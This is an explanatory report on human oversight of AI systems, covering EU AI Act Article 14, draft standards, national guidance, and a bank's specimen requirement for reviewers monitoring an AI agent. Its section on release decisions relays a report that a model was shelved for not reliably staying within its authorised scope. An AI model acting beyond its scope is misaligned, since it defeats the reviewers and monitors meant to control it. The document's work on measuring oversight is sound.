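Between full tests, an organisation can plant some cases each month and track d′ and the criterion separately. Fifty harmful planted cases a month give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points around a hit rate of 85%, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline. To detect a slow decline, the organisation can pool six months of results, which reduces the margin to about 4 points. Outcomes such as interval cancers appear years later, so the organisation can use them to confirm that a procedure worked but not as an early warning.

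Records from normal use also have gaps that more of the same data won't fill. If a reviewer blocks a payment, nobody may learn whether it was fraudulent, and if the reviewer approves a harmful change, the harm may stay hidden. Independent checks on a random sample of approvals and blocks partly fill these gaps. Where the stakes are low, the organisation can also let a small random share of cases through without review. The difference in harm between those cases and the reviewed ones directly and continuously measures how much harm the reviewers prevent. Where the stakes are too high for that, the organisation can hide the AI's output from reviewers on a random share of cases, which shows whether the AI still helps them and whether they can still do the work without it.

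## Writing the requirement and checking compliance

An organisation that can measure how well its reviewers perform can also specify how well they must perform. Most current rules require that a person be able to understand, correct and stop an AI system, but not that the person succeed at any particular rate.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or medical diagnosis. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* has five paragraphs:

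| Paragraph | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider designs the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it in use | How often oversight must succeed to count as effective |
| 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse | How much risk may remain |
| 3 | The measures match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds them in, specifies them for the deployer, or does both | Which measures suit which level of risk |
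| 4(a) and (c) | Reviewers can understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly | How anyone checks that they understand |
| 4(b) | Reviewers can remain aware that they may rely too much on the output (automation bias) | Whether they must actually rely on it less |
| 4(d) | Reviewers can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | How quickly they must be able to do so |
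| 4(e) | Reviewers can intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure | What counts as a safe state |
| 5 | For remote biometric identification, at least two competent, trained and authorised people separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it | How independent the two checks must be |

The provider has to enable the abilities in paragraph 4 only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple system may need less than a complex one.

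The two-person rule in paragraph 5 mainly protects people from false matches. Like any rule that requires two reviewers to agree, it also leaves more true matches unconfirmed. That tradeoff is reasonable when a false match could lead to an arrest. But the rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in those fields can lead to detention or deportation.

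None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, according to the amending regulation (EUR-Lex). Under the amended *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

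A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 that has never had to comply with Article 14. Buyers can make compliance a condition of the contract.

Another gap is that Article 6(3) takes some systems out of the high-risk category because they only support a human decision. The provider itself judges whether this exemption applies. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that people may rely too much on a system that is only meant to support them. The exemption can therefore remove the protection against automation bias because a person is nominally in charge. As a partial check, the 2026 amendments still require the provider to register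 the system and document its reasoning, which national authorities can ask to see.

### What "remain aware" requires

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU rule that names one. The wording is weak enough that a provider could read "remain aware" as a duty to put a warning in the manual. The fact-checking experiments suggest that this would achieve little, since people still relied too much on the AI after seeing several warnings.

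Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading. Paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider that never checks whether its measures worked has not met the requirement. This reading fits the article's purpose better, but courts can't settle the question until the duties apply.

The Act also names automation bias only among the provider's duties, although the provider controls just some of its causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides each reviewer's caseload and training, and whether a manager criticises them for slowing things down. Article 26 requires deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Laux and Ruschemeier think this plausibly includes a duty to address automation bias wherever the deployer controls the cause.

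Training records are weak evidence that a deployer has met such a duty. The amended Article 4 requires providers and deployers to support their staff's "AI literacy", but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. A training certificate can therefore satisfy Article 4 without showing that its holder can spot a wrong answer.

A breach would be hard to prove. If a radiologist misses a bleed that the AI also missed, they might have missed it without the AI too. Showing bias usually takes many decisions, and re-running them as an experiment is expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mainly on psychologists, who could examine what reviewers had been told and how long they spent on each case. If a reviewer approved hundreds of complex cases in four seconds each, the time stamps would show they weren't checking, but not which errors a proper check would have caught.

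The parties may not even agree on the right answer. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier work, a hiring system's provider counts a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The ratio is 75%, so the system fails the provider's test, but the employer may still judge the process fair. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such statistics. The ratio can also change a lot when there are so few applicants, since selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. A requirement for reviewers to catch unfair results needs to specify which definition of unfairness applies and how many cases are needed to assess it.

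Rules that mention only over-reliance can lead reviewers to rely on the system too little. A provider that wants to avoid blame for automation bias has an incentive to design a system that encourages people to reject its output. The harm from wrong rejections would fall on the deployer and the people affected. Setting a limit on false alarms as well as a minimum hit rate removes this incentive.

Meeting Article 14 also doesn't determine whether a decision counts as human under data protection law. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the final decision relied decisively on an automated score, even though a bank employee formally made it. A bank could satisfy the AI Act and still be making automated decisions, which Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts.

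### The draft European standard

Standards are supposed to specify what Article 14 leaves open, and the European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard* gets a presumption of conformity, which means an authority has to prove that the system breaks the law. The presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

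The standard on human oversight is at an earlier stage. In December 2025, the plan was still to cover oversight in the same document as logging and transparency. Oversight now has a separate draft, prEN 18229-3, which appeared in the British listing, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 30 July. The German version followed on 7 August, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October 2026 as the end of the German public enquiry. The text may still change, and following it does not yet give a provider any legal protection.

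The table of contents that DIN publishes covers many of the problems that reviewers face in practice:

- **Time to react.** The draft has a clause on the "reaction timeframe" and another on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. A provider would be wise to work out how long a reviewer has between the first sign of trouble and the harm before it relies on one.
- **Overload.** A clause on "overload and conflict" comes under risk management, which suggests that the drafters treat too much work as a risk of the system and not just a staffing matter.
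- **Kinds of oversight.** The draft divides measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. None of the three headings refers to approval before an action, although the part on biometric identification includes technical means to prevent the release of results that nobody has reviewed.
- **Automation bias.** Awareness and testing have separate clauses. If the final standard makes testing compulsory, a warning in the manual will no longer be enough for providers that follow it.
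- **Controls.** Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output each have their own clause, as does the transition to a safe state.
- **Work left to the deployer.** One clause limits the residual risk for measures that the deployer carries out. This could stop providers from meeting the requirement by passing the hardest work to their customers.

Headings don't show how strict the clauses are. A clause headed "Testing for automation bias" could require an experiment with real reviewers or a short questionnaire. An organisation that buys the draft should check whether this clause specifies who takes the test, what counts as a pass and what happens after a failure.

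### Guidance from Spain, the United States and ISO

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to Article 14. Its most useful idea is a *forced-error mode*, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to see whether reviewers notice. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to recognise the error, mark it and enter the right dose. The provider builds this mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and for training.

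AESIA restricts forced errors to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real error, which is a sensible precaution for insulin. But reviewers who know they are being tested are likely to be more careful than usual. Where software can safely remove planted errors, planting them in normal work gives a better estimate of how often reviewers catch errors.

The guide is less convincing on how much people should review. For high-risk uses, AESIA generally recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many. The evidence on rare errors and approval fatigue suggests that reviewers who have to approve everything will end up examining very little. The guide also lists 32 kinds of document that a provider or deployer can keep, including a manual for the forced-error mode but not the results of using it.

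The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation that follows it defines who oversees the AI system, documents and assesses the oversight process, and makes someone responsible for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The framework is a good way to find missing roles, but NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, so two organisations can both follow it and hold their reviewers to very different standards.

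ISO has also been working on guidance for human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, which was a committee draft in 2025. European standards can adopt international ones only where their aims match those of the AI Act. The Commission has already decided that an ISO standard on AI management systems does not meet this condition, and has asked for a new one. Following ISO/IEC 42105 may therefore not satisfy Article 14.

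### Who decides whether to release a model

AI developers also rely on human judgement to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Their safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but somebody has to judge whether a model has crossed one and whether the safeguards are adequate.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the final decision to the chief executive or a designee. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the board can reverse the decision. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and informed the board. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around risk reports and safety roadmaps. Semafor reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

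These decision-makers sometimes hold a model back. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

One such decision is weak evidence of how often the same people would approve a dangerous model. Nobody can estimate a hit rate for release decisions, because each company makes only a few a year and rarely learns what a shelved model would have done. The people who decide also have a strong commercial interest in releasing. An auditor can still check whether the company wrote its thresholds before it saw the results, whether outsiders examined the evidence, and whether the company recorded internal objections and answered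 them.

### Checklists and tests

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check whether an organisation complies with Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that reviewers have been trained and told about automation bias, and that a stop button exists. Alternatively, researchers can run an empirical test in which reviewers oversee the system for a set period, and record whether they notice its errors, intervene when necessary and override incorrect outputs.

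A checklist is quick and suits questions with a clear answer, such as whether a reviewer has permission to halt the system. But even a detailed checklist can fail to establish that oversight works. The permission prompts that Anthropic tested would have passed a simple checklist, since they showed the command and let people reject it, yet few testers rejected the dangerous command.

Testing costs much more, and small companies may be unable to afford it. It needs people who can design experiments, and a result from one hospital may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues add that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test, or whether a software update or a change of staff should require a new one.

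They suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. However, a checklist can give a clear but wrong result, as it would have for the permission prompts, so it is safer to base the decision to test on how much harm an error could cause. A missing stop button or an untrained reviewer is reason enough to fail the system without a test. If everything on the list is in place and an error could cause serious harm, the organisation has to show that its reviewers catch errors.

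Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because the organisation can justify it in hindsight as the best available. Writing down the pass mark before the test prevents this.

### Green's objection to oversight requirements

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requirements for human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they assumed people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that people often can't. According to Green, such policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and both the agency and the vendor can then avoid responsibility for the harm.

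Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead, in two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the human oversight it plans will work. The public then reviews this justification, and the agency can adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

Others accept much of the diagnosis but want to repair human oversight. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux argues that institutions should expect overseers to fail, much as democracies limit the power of officials they don't fully trust. His remedies include fixed terms for overseers, decisions by several people and a duty to give reasons.

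Gaube and colleagues also acknowledge that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, but they treat this as a problem designers can find in advance. They ask whether reviewers have the right information, whether they can notice the relevant signs, interpret them correctly and act, and whether any available action would reduce the risk. If any answer is no, adding a reviewer won't help.

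Green's claim is too strong if it means that people can never do this work. In the fact-checking study, people improved on the AI for the cases it was least sure about, and radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial worked well with AI support. But he is right that the organisation should have to produce the evidence, since the same studies show how much the result depends on the task and the design. A private company can adopt this part of his proposal without a public vote. The vote lets the people affected decide whether to use the algorithm at all, but it can't make up for missing evidence, because a popular system with ineffective reviewers is still unsafe.

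### A specimen requirement

The bank whose agent maintains customer accounts could write a requirement that meets Green's demand for evidence. Account maintenance is probably not a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the bank would do this by choice.

The bank uses Gaube and colleagues' template to structure the requirement. It first describes the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. It then describes the oversight task in the same way, including the tools that support reviewers and how those tools might fail. Finally, the bank sets out how reviewers monitor the agent, assess risks, decide and intervene. The template calls for measurable outcomes but doesn't set a minimum, so the bank has to set its own.

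One way to find the minimum is to ask when reviewers are better than the cheapest alternative, which is to block every flagged change automatically. With the bank's earlier figures, automatic blocking wrongly stops 420 harmless changes a day at $10 each, or $4,200. Review costs $1,000 a day in pay. It also costs $200 for each of the 80 harmful flagged changes that reviewers miss and $10 for each harmless one they block. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, review is cheaper when

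80(1 − H) × 200 + 420F × 10 + 1,000 < 4,200

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the hit rate H has to be above 81.3%. The bank could round this up to a minimum of 82% and set a maximum false-alarm rate of 7%. Reviewers who only just met both limits would cost $4,174 a day, slightly less than automatic blocking.

| | Requirement | Evidence an auditor should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered | Reviewers check every change that the monitor flags. Separate staff check 200 unflagged changes a day, chosen at random | The agent's full log, matched against the review log, and the program that draws the sample |
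| Trigger | The monitor's flag starts a review, and the agent can't remove the flag | A history of the monitor's settings, and a trial with harmful changes that the auditor supplies |
| Time limit | Changes of password, payee or address wait for a decision. If nobody decides within 24 hours, the bank rejects the change and tells the customer. Other flagged changes take effect at once, and reviewers check them by the end of the next working day | Time stamps for every case, including the longest waits |
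| Workload | Reviewers have three minutes per change on average, and nobody handles more than 105 a day | Staff rotas, and the share of decisions made in a few seconds |
| Information shown | The screen shows the customer's request, the record before and after the change, and the reason for the flag. The agent's explanation appears only after the reviewer's first verdict | A demonstration on the live system, and the recorded first verdicts |
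| Reviewer's powers | Reviewers can reject, correct or reverse a change, and can stop the agent without asking anyone | Results of a stop drill, and records of how managers treated people who stopped the agent needlessly |
| Minimum performance | The hit rate is at least 82%, with 95% confidence, and the false-alarm rate is at most 7% | Raw results, the correct answers, and the bank's investigations of blocked changes |
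| Test frequency | The bank tests reviewers every quarter, and again after any major change to the agent, monitor, screen or team | The test dates, compared with a log of those changes |
| If reviewers miss the minimum | From the next day the bank blocks all flagged changes automatically and lets customers appeal, until reviewers pass a new test | Proof that the switch to automatic blocking works, and records of what happened after any failed test |

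The quarterly test could use 1,000 planted harmful changes, or about 11 a day. Reviewing them would take the team just over half an hour a day and raise the share of harmful cases from 16% to about 18%, too little to make reviewers much more suspicious than usual. The team would have to catch at least 841 of the 1,000 to show with 95% confidence that its true hit rate is above 82%.

A team with a true hit rate of 85% would pass about four times out of five, and one with 87% would almost always pass. With a smaller test, a good team would fail more often unless the bank lowered the pass mark, and then a team that isn't good enough would be more likely to pass.

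An auditor should check how difficult the planted cases are, because any team would do well on easy ones. The bank can base the cases on real frauds that customers later reported, and the auditor can add some that nobody at the bank has seen. The results apply only to the reviewers who took the test.

The cost figures need the same scrutiny, since the minimum hit rate depends on them. If a missed harm costs $300 instead of $200, reviewers need a hit rate above 87.5%, and the bank should replace a team that catches 85% with automatic blocking. The auditor should ask who chose the $200, whether it includes the customers' losses as well as the bank's, and whether anyone changed it after seeing the test results.
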